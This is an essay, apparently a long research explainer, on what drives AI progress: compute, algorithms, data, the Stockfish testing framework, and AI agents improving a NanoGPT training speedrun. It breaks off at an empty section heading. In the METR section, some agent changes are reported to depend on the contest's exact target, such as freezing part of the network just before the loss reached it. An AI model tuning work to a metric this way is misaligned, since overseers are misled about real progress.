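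On average, a model's score rose by 0.168 for each 2.7-fold increase in compute (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). Among the most capable models, the part of the score that compute didn't explain rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, developers would have had to multiply their compute by about six each year (exp(0.297/0.168)).

The scores of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year in total. Better algorithms therefore contributed a little over half of the improvement and compute a little under half, much like Grace's estimate for chess. The uncertainty is large, though. The three Llama families gave central estimates of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold a year, with a full range from no gain to 50-fold. Ho, Denain and colleagues also had to assume that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, because they had too little data to test this assumption.

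Other researchers have produced very different estimates. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, and assumed that investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues take a figure of 3.5-fold a year from that paper, and tenfold a year from *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability.

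| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 operations | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the compute of the time | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.5- to 3-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages of training | 3.5-fold |
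| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Anson Ho | All stages of training | 10-fold |
| MIRI | All stages of training, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The lower figures cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The higher ones also count later training, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining. MIRI's figure also depends heavily on its starting points. Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 probably used a lot of compute to make up for weaker algorithms, so a later model can easily match them with much less.

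### Anthropic's claim that algorithms now dominate

Outside researchers have had to guess the training compute of most leading models since 2024, because companies keep it secret. In December 2026 Anthropic released some information about its Claude models. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on dividing compute and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable models in the world, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

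Anthropic said that it trained most of 2026's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). In the same report, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, so other companies may have relied more on compute. Because the statement covers only "most" models, the largest Claude models could still have used more than 10^26 operations, as a forum user pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

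Kaplan's claim is compatible with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues because the two are about different things. Gundlach and colleagues studied pretraining up to 2023. Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, although such models also use much more compute each time they answer. Anyone who counted only training compute would attribute all of that gain to better algorithms.

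Algorithms could also look dominant at a company like Anthropic because their benefits depend on scale. A training run of 10^26 operations is several thousand times larger than the one Gundlach and colleagues took as typical of 2023, and a method that barely helps a small model may help a great deal at that size. Algorithms could then account for most of the recent improvement while still depending on the compute that developers had already built up.

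A company's estimate of its algorithmic progress can depend on how much compute it uses to compare old and new algorithms. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025, and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. But part of that gain exists only because the 2026 model had more compute. With the 2025 budget of 10^25 operations, the 2026 algorithms might produce a model that the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match, a gain of 2.5-fold.

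Davidson guesses that companies compare each new model with a recent one in roughly this way, in which case growing compute inflates their estimates only a little. It affects comparisons with the LSTMs of 2012 far more. If he is right, the Transformer's growing lead over LSTMs can't explain Anthropic's claim, since its recent models are all Transformers. Most of the gain would have to come from newer improvements.

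Finding those improvements takes compute as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A small final training run can therefore follow a very large amount of experimental computing. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. Scale dependence makes this worse, because a method that helps only large models may look useless in a small test.

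## How are better algorithms found?

Chess programmers can usually test an idea at full size instead of guessing from a small test how it will work. They have the new version of an engine play the old one, and a test game takes about a minute of processor time. Since 2013 Stockfish's developers have done this with a system called Fishtest, which sends the games to volunteers' computers.

### One change to Stockfish

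Suppose a programmer thinks Stockfish should spend less time on a certain kind of unpromising move. She copies the program, edits a few lines and submits the result to Fishtest. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* requires her to keep the change small and test each idea separately. Volunteers' computers then play the edited version against the current one, with ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move. If the new version passes, she enters it for a second test with six times as much thinking time. The maintainers review changes that pass both tests and may refuse one that makes the program much more complicated.

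Playing a fixed number of games would waste computing time on changes that are plainly bad. Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, which checks the results as they arrive and stops once they are clear enough. It compares two hypotheses about how much strength the change adds. These are 0 and 2 points in the first test and 0.5 and 2.5 in the second, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. The points are a version of Elo, rescaled so that the length of a test doesn't depend on how many games end in draws. For the first test, Fishtest keeps calculating the log-likelihood ratio:

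LLR = ln(probability of the results if the gain is 2 / probability of the results if the gain is 0)

The ratio starts at zero and rises when the results fit a 2-point gain better than no gain. Fishtest accepts the change if the ratio reaches 2.94, rejects it if the ratio falls to −2.94, and otherwise keeps playing. At either limit the results are 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, because e^2.94 is about 19. A change that adds no strength therefore has about a 5% chance of passing the first test and less than a 0.25% chance of passing both.

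A change worth one point is the hardest to judge because it lies halfway between the two hypotheses. By the standard formulas, testing it takes about 260,000 games on average. A change that makes the engine two points worse fails after about 60,000 games.

Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* explains that Fishtest also needs fewer games because it scores them in pairs. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colors, so an opening that favors White helps each engine once. The document also describes a check for volunteers' computers whose results look statistically odd.

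In one example from *Creating my first test*, a developer proposes removing a term from the formula that scales the neural network's score. Shorter code is worth having even if the engine plays no better, so tests of simplifications compare the hypothesis of a 1.75-point Elo loss with that of a 0.25-point gain. The first test stopped after 38,008 games, with 10,234 wins and 10,021 losses. The second took 91,232 games, and the new version won 139 more than it lost, a lead of about half an Elo point. Scoring games in pairs cut the random variation in the first test by more than half, so without it the test would have needed roughly twice as many games.

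### Tuning numbers automatically

Many ideas in a chess engine come down to a number, such as how much to reduce the search depth for a quiet move, and nobody knows the best value. Fishtest can adjust these numbers by a method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It plays two games between a version with the number raised by a small amount c and a version with the number lowered by c. It then sets

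new value = old value + c × r × (wins − losses)

where the wins and losses are those of the version with the higher number, and r controls the size of the step. Suppose the value is 100, c is 10 and r is 0.01. If the higher version wins one game and draws the other, the value moves to 100.1. Luck decides most pairs of games, but over tens of thousands of them the steps in the right direction add up. Both c and r shrink as the tuning goes on, so the value settles down.

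SPSA can adjust many numbers in the same two games, so it needs little computation. But *Creating my first test* warns that tuning too many at once produces mostly random changes, and that numbers the engine rarely uses may hardly move.

### Thousands of small steps, and one large one

Stockfish's developers tested nearly 13,000 changes to the chess engine for version 15, released in April 2022, and kept the best 200, or about one in 65. The new version was 36 Elo points stronger than the last, so each change they kept added less than a fifth of a point on average. Volunteers' computers had played roughly a billion test games in a year. By November 2026 they had played more than 10 billion in total, using over 20,900 years of processor time.

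Stockfish has continued to improve. Stockfish 18, from January 2026, was up to 46 points stronger than Stockfish 17, and Stockfish 19, from September, was up to 44 points stronger than Stockfish 18. These figures come from matches between versions of the same engine, which tend to exaggerate improvement. The Computer Chess Index (2026) put Stockfish 18 31 points above Stockfish 17 in short games and 10 points above it in longer ones.

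Gary Linscott, who set up Fishtest, wrote in the forum thread *sprt and margin of error* that he had optimized its settings for measuring small improvements. The largest recent improvement, NNUE, came from outside Fishtest. Yu Nasu invented it in 2018 for programs that play shogi, or Japanese chess, and in early 2020 another Japanese programmer, Hisayori Noda, put it into an experimental version of Stockfish.

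NNUE's inputs describe where each piece stands in relation to the king. A typical move changes only a few of them, so the engine can update part of the network's first layer instead of recalculating all of it. Even so, the network halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine per second, but it evaluated them so much better that the engine became far stronger. In the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE, is 168 points above Stockfish 11 in short games and 105 above it in longer ones.

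Fishtest could confirm this gain but probably couldn't have led programmers to it step by step. A half-finished network would have lost to the hand-written rules, so the test would have rejected it. Shogi programmers had to develop the method first, for their own purposes.

After NNUE was added to the engine, smaller changes improved it further. Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat. In August 2026 the developers adopted a network trained with AdamW, a standard method from general machine learning. According to the commit message in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026), the new network was a little slower, but its better evaluation outweighed this in very long games. In chess, too, a quick test would therefore undervalue some improvements, but programmers can check by playing longer games.

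### From a small trial to a full training run

Testing a machine learning idea at full size means training a very large model, so researchers start with a small one. Much of what outsiders know about this process comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

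One of their ideas was Muon, a new optimizer, which is the procedure that uses a model's errors to adjust its parameters. Muon evens out each adjustment so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. In October 2024 it cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that developers later adopted Muon for much larger models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the model in the contest.

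Like Stockfish's developers with NNUE, the speedrun's contributors gained most from methods that other people had already worked out. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, sorted 77 records by where the idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, techniques that contributors adapted made it another 3 times faster, and ideas they invented during the contest, including Muon, made it 1.6 times faster. The invented ideas mostly came later, after contributors had used up the known ones.

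A trial in the speedrun costs about 40 cents, at around $2 an hour for each chip. A contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute", and two of the most prolific contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. Training a full-size model costs far more. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the lowest of these figures imply 86 million chip-hours and a cost of about $130 million, hundreds of millions of times the cost of a speedrun trial.

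Companies can't afford to test every idea at full scale, so they try ideas on small models, repeat the promising ones on larger models, and commit to a final run only when fairly confident. Each step costs more than the last because a larger model needs more computation for each word of training text, and developers usually train it on more text.

Researchers who rely on small trials can undervalue improvements that depend on scale, such as the Transformer. They can also overvalue tricks that help small models but not large ones.

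Small trials are also noisy. Two runs of the same recipe reach slightly different losses if they start from different random numbers. They differ a little even with the same random numbers, because the chips don't always do their calculations in the same order. This variation can hide a real gain of half a percent unless researchers repeat the run many times. They can afford to repeat a 40-cent run, but not one that costs millions of dollars.

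### How much experiments cost

Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024 went on final training runs. Press reports said that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training compute that year, plus an amount for research compute that Epoch AI took to mean another $2 billion. Epoch AI then estimated that the final runs for OpenAI's released models had cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion total (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

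They found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their spending before going public. Final runs took 12.3% of the research compute budget at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

Besides testing algorithms, the remaining 90% at OpenAI paid for generating artificial training data and for training models that OpenAI never released. The experiments' share of the actual calculations would also be lower than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Still, OpenAI probably spent several times as much on finding out what to train as on the final training runs. Epoch AI reported that the company expected its total research and development compute spending to rise to about $9 billion in 2025.

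### Programs that search for algorithms

SPSA only adjusts numbers that a programmer has chosen. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, at Google, automated more of the work with a method called neural architecture search. They had one neural network propose designs for other networks, trained each design to classify small images, and used its accuracy as the reward for the network that proposed it. After trying 12,800 designs, they had one about as good as the best human designs. But the search could only combine parts that the researchers listed in advance.

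Language models removed that restriction, because they can edit the program itself. Google's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, has language models propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically, and uses the best as starting points for further changes. Cunningham and Shetty report that it made a key operation in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster. It also improved job scheduling in Google's data centers, which freed 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide.

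Others soon built similar systems. In January 2026 TTT-Discover, which keeps training its language model on the problem it is solving, beat the best human version of an operation used in protein folding by more than 15%. In March the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent running for two days to improve the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the training time by about 11%. That success rate, about one in 35, was higher than Stockfish's, but far fewer people had already tried to improve the code.

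Karpathy wrote that the improvements were real but not groundbreaking research. METR reached a similar view of four NanoGPT records that contestants had set with help from AI agents. None of the four records used a deep new idea, but most human records from the same period didn't either. One agent did find that a setting in the program had no effect, an error people had missed for months.

### The apple-picking model

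Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent to a robot that helps a person pick apples. The robot is fast and cheap but can reach only the lower branches. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm, and the share still on the tree is

apples remaining = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples that the robot can reach. The amounts spent on human and robot picking are x_H and x_A, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which the person and the robot find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only the person can pick.

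Suppose the robot can reach 40% of the apples and, for the same money, finds them ten times as fast as the person (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000).

| Spending | Apples left by the robot alone | Apples left by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 75% | 90% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 61% |
| $10,000 | 60% | 37% |

The robot is well ahead after $1,000, but the person overtakes it soon after $5,000, and further spending on the robot achieves almost nothing. In this model, two robots are worth less than two people because both robots reach for the same apples. The best plan is to use the robot first and switch to the person when a dollar spent on either buys the same progress. A new generation of robots with longer arms brings another burst of progress, followed by another slowdown.

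The point where the two are equal is one measure of an agent's ability. Cunningham and Shetty thought that agents in March 2026 could do the equivalent of a week to a month of a professional's work on well-studied problems before getting stuck. They based this on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence.

### Testing the model on NanoGPT

In July 2026, METR (2026) tried to find this point by experiment. It had six AI models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a record set in March. Each run was limited to five days and $10,000, including chips. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to make training 1% faster, which costs roughly $2,500.

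The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came only from selecting lucky runs, and it disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, equal to two or three days of a person's work. METR calls the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress the expenditure horizon, and put it at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

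These figures depend heavily on the estimate for human work. If people need only $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. Agents had also already made some improvements to the starting point, so some of the easiest ones were no longer available.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 70% of them. He particularly liked how GPT-5.5 had reorganized the loading of training data. But he described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", and thought it would be less useful for other models. He would have rejected changes that depended too closely on the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before the loss reached that target. Such changes are another reason success in a small trial may not carry over to a full training run.

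Newer models have done much better on a related task. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs with 18 models, in a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and GPT-5.5, in a run of about a day, closed 8%.

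These percentages can't be compared directly with METR's. Prime Intellect's agents started well behind the human record, with many known improvements still to rediscover, and none produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found much the same ideas, but the better ones ran better experiments. They repeated borderline results, went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe, and removed old changes that no longer helped.

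Fable 5's run also suggests that the apple-picking model's ceiling is too abrupt. Progress slowed a great deal but didn't stop. The run saved 280 steps in its first day and another 284 over the following week or so. In METR's study too, the newer models kept finding improvements after spending thousands of dollars, and each doubling of the budget added a roughly similar amount of improvement.

### An algorithm that comes with a proof

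In October 2026, AI systems found an algorithm that was hard to discover. It solves 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n attempts. People had found faster methods, but their running time still grew exponentially with n. Many computer scientists believed that no algorithm could avoid this, a conjecture known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

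OpenAI published a refutation with a computer-checked proof on October 26. Anthropic (2026) published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. If it grew like the square root of n, for example, a problem with four times as many variables would only double the exponent. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

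This result is evidence that AI can find more than shallow improvements. It also avoided the main difficulty of machine learning research, which is having to test an algorithm on small cases and hope the pattern continues, because a proof covers problems of every size. The proof doesn't establish that the algorithm is fast on problems of practical size, since an algorithm can be faster on large enough problems and still be slower on every problem people need to solve.

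### When ideas are cheaper than tests

Nobody has a comparable proof that a new optimizer will improve a trillion-parameter model, and language models have no clear measure of success like winning a game. Developers can measure a model's loss precisely, but they also want it to write good code, answer questions correctly and follow instructions, and a change may help with one of these and harm another. METR points out that much of AI research doesn't consist of improving a single number. Fishtest can accept a change automatically because every developer agrees on what a stronger chess engine is, whereas somebody often has to decide which results matter for a language model.

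People thought of most of the changes Fishtest tested, and volunteers' computers could keep up with them. An AI agent can propose changes much faster. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in a single METR run, all of which needed testing. Even on NanoGPT, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, although METR thinks a better setup would have wasted less. As ideas become easier to produce, testing them will make up more of the cost of progress.

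Agents should therefore help soonest where tests are quick and their results are clear, such as making a finished model run faster or finding better prompts for it. In April 2026 Cunningham and Shetty guessed that pretraining would be harder for agents, because researchers wait a long time to learn whether a change works at scale. It would be less difficult if researchers could tell from small trials which ideas will keep working in large models. Muon still helped in a trillion-parameter model, but the same contest produced dozens of other improvements, and its results alone could not have shown which one would help at that size.

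## What does data contribute?

A game between two versions of a chess engine tests an idea, but it can also be data from which a program learns. For most of the history of computer chess, engines learned little from data, which mainly supplied ready-made answers for the beginning and end of a game.

An opening book lists good replies to common opening moves, so the engine can play them without searching. An endgame table gives the result of every position with only a few pieces left, assuming best play on both sides. Programmers build the table backwards from checkmate. They mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. Positions left unmarked are draws.

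The largest endgame tables cover positions with up to seven pieces and take up 140 terabytes. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke put their value at about 50 Elo points, roughly what Stockfish gains from one new release. He thought opening books made little difference, and probably less as engines got better. An engine that searches well finds most of the moves in these books anyway.

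### How AlphaZero made its own data

In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without any human games. Its neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are worth considering and who is likely to win. The program produces its training data through self-play, in which it plays both sides of a game and uses these estimates to guide its search for each move. The network then learns to predict the moves that the search chose and the result of the game. The improved network guides a better search, which produces better games for the next round of training.

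AlphaZero reached the level of Stockfish 8 after four hours of training and finished after nine. Over those nine hours, DeepMind used about 5,000 specialized chips to play 44 million games, which would have taken a single chip about five years.

In 100 games against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a score that corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. In another 1,200 games from twelve popular openings, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24, a lead of about 80 points. The conditions didn't suit Stockfish, which had no opening book and had to spend a fixed minute on each move instead of saving time for difficult positions.

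Self-play works because the rules of chess give every game a definite result. A program can recognize checkmate or a draw without human help, so each game gets a correct label with almost no effort. The result doesn't show which moves were good, since a player can blunder and still win, but over millions of games the better moves lead to more wins. The program also always has an opponent of its own strength. More compute is enough to produce more chess data, so data is hardly a separate driver of progress in chess.

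Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, copied AlphaZero's method using volunteers' computers and beat Stockfish in two championship finals, in 2019 and 2020. After Stockfish switched to NNUE in 2020, its developers began training its networks partly on positions from Leela. The 2023 announcement of Stockfish 16 mentions "the ongoing utilization of Leela's data". Leela's network is much larger and slower than Stockfish's, and it evaluates a single position more accurately. Training on its output gives Stockfish's network some of that accuracy while keeping it small enough to evaluate millions of positions a second.

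### How much human text is there?

A language model can't start from the rules of English and practice writing in the same way, because no program can score an essay with certainty. Developers instead began with text people had already written. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that most of modern AI's intelligence comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

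Training sets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, from billions of data points to trillions, according to Bengio and colleagues. Some of this growth is needed to keep up with compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, if compute quadruples each year, the amount of training text should about double.

People don't write nearly fast enough to keep up with the demand for training data. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later revised to cover models up to 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that there are 510 trillion tokens of public text, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. A token is the word or fragment of a word that a model reads, and takes up about four bytes. They based the estimate on the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and allowed for the uncertainty in each figure.

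Much of this text is too low in quality to use. Villalobos and colleagues thought that developers could train on 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. But developers can train a model on good text several times, which has the same effect as having three to five times as much of it. These adjustments roughly cancel out and leave the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

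The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. At the 2.4-fold annual growth that Villalobos and colleagues measured, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The forecast is therefore that developers will use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. This could happen about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on extra text, as they often do to make the finished model cheaper to run. Bengio and colleagues, counting only high-quality text, estimate a much smaller stock of about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets are already close to that.

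Paying people to write more wouldn't help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Using private messages and social media posts might postpone the shortage by a year and a half, but it would seriously violate privacy.

So far, progress in pretraining hasn't slowed as it might in a shortage of text. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. If scarce text was a constraint, OpenAI found a way around it, at least for predicting code. These figures alone don't show whether it did so with better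 data, better algorithms or more compute.

### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

Developers have also changed the kind of data they use. They filter web pages for quality, have models write synthetic data, and build tasks for models to practice on. Forecasters usually count every gain that compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argued that these changes in data account for a large part of it.

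Millidge's main example compares two open models. Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, much like the questions in benchmarks, whereas Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. He expects that Llama 2 would still be better at answering questions about internet spam or obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests models on those topics.

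Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, and training on more text takes more compute, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of data from that of compute. Millidge's other evidence is what companies pay for data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written examples and labels, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year, which he thought came mostly from big AI companies. People with doctorates and medical degrees write questions and example answers, and programmers build replicas of websites such as Amazon for AI agents to practice on.

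Millidge admitted that he was arguing from experience and without detailed evidence. He suggested training model designs from 2022 and 2025 on data from both years, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

Patel and Han have since run a similar experiment with small models. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, 10^19 operations, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of these gains.

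Patel and Han concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the savings in compute clearly overlap. The two gains would multiply to 44-fold, but Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is not much more than better data achieved alone. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap when they replaced the parts of a language model one at a time.

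How good a dataset appears also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, scored lower than models trained on the dataset it followed, probably because the tests were mainly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Programming tests might have reversed that result.

Better data may matter less for large models. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so careful filtering helps it a lot, but a large one can absorb great quantities of mediocre text. Patel and Han also think the main value of many better model designs is that they made very large training runs possible, which compute savings don't measure. So their result supports Millidge for small models in pretraining, but it can't establish whether the same is true of the leading models.

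### Could better algorithms make up for scarce data?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who produced the 22,000-fold estimate of algorithmic progress, by contrast see most of that progress as "data-augmenting", according to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues. This means that newer methods get more out of the same data. If a new method learns as much from one trillion words as an old one learned from two trillion, the effect is the same as doubling the data. A shortage of text would then do little harm, because better algorithms would keep getting more out of the text available.

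This looks like the opposite of Millidge's view, but their evidence is consistent with both. Their analysis accounts for how much text each model trained on but not the quality of that text, so a model trained on better text would also appear to have learned more from each word. Both views could be partly right. The 22,000-fold estimate is based on how well models predict general text, and practice questions written for benchmarks would improve those predictions much less than they would improve benchmark scores.

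The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same collection of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed collection only so much. If most past gains came from filtering, those gains will run out unless synthetic data provides new ones. Gains from methods that help models learn more from each word might continue longer, although researchers would have to keep finding new methods.

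Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks that better data and scale-dependent methods such as the Transformer both matter, but he isn't sure that either explanation works quantitatively. He finds synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of the case for data. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a large one, much as Stockfish learns from Leela. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model it learned from and took only 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. But some studies tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. On the other hand, models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and Ho thought better data explained this more easily than scale-dependent methods did.

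### Which tasks are like chess?

General AI can make its own training data for any task where a computer can check the result, as it can in chess. In mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean can confirm every step of a proof that a person or model has written in Lean's programming language. For software, programmers write tests that run a program and compare its output with the right answer. During training, a model attempts a problem many times, the checker marks each attempt, and the training program makes the successful approaches more likely. Bengio and colleagues report that developers trained recent reasoning models on millions of chains of reasoning that the models had generated themselves.

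A computer can check a formal proof even if no human has understood it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results that AI systems had produced on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One of these was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are very hard to solve even approximately. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the proofs had apparently been understood by any human yet.

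Lean can therefore check proofs that no person could check in the same time, just as the rules of chess determine the result of a game that no grandmaster fully understands. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, about how sharply waves can focus, on October 18 and had a Lean version the next day, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026). A proof that passes Lean's check can become a training example for a later model.

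Mathematics still differs from chess in how a program can start learning. Two players who move at random will eventually finish a game, and an untrained program can learn from the result. A model that wrote random symbols would practically never prove a theorem, so the checker would reject everything and the model would learn nothing. Millidge points out that this kind of training began to work partly because language models had become good enough to succeed some of the time. They had learned to do so from human text, which AlphaZero never needed. Even in October 2026, OpenAI's model had results for only 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had attempted.

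People also have to decide what to check. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to make sure the statement matches the original problem. Software tests are weaker, because they cover only the cases somebody thought of, and a faulty program can pass them all. The rules of chess define winning completely, so nobody has to write a new definition for each game.

Many other tasks have no reliable check. Bengio and colleagues give creative writing, strategic planning and forming scientific hypotheses as examples. If models keep training on their own unchecked output, errors can build up from one generation to the next. Villalobos and colleagues warn that the output can also become more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Developers could also train a separate model to judge the answers, but such a model makes mistakes, and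 in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues called the approach largely theoretical.

### Does practice on checkable tasks help with other tasks?

The lack of a check would matter much less if practice in mathematics and programming made models better at everything else. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This is good evidence that such training adds a lot to what a model learns from text, but weaker evidence that the benefits spread to other subjects, because benchmarks for leading models include a great deal of mathematics, science and code.

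Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a case in which the gains from recent training may not have spread far. An index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark kept rising at the same rate as before, while progress on Epoch AI's other measures sped up around the time developers introduced reasoning models and used more reinforcement learning. Models taking the WeirdML test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on such conditions. If that is the reason, the gains carried over poorly even to another kind of programming.

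According to Bengio and colleagues, most evidence on reasoning techniques in early 2026 still came from mathematics and programming, and experts disagreed about whether the benefits would extend to other fields. They wanted more tests in areas such as law and science.

Developers also pay for copies of individual websites and for specialists in one field after another. They would have less reason to do this if practice on one task carried over easily to others. Millidge took this as a sign that models still lacked some central ability to learn, and so expected human-level general AI slightly later. He thought that covering every human skill this way would be extremely slow and expensive. But companies might buy such data even if practice carried over fairly well, because training directly on a task may still be the quickest way to sell a product that does it.

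## Do competition and coordination speed up research?

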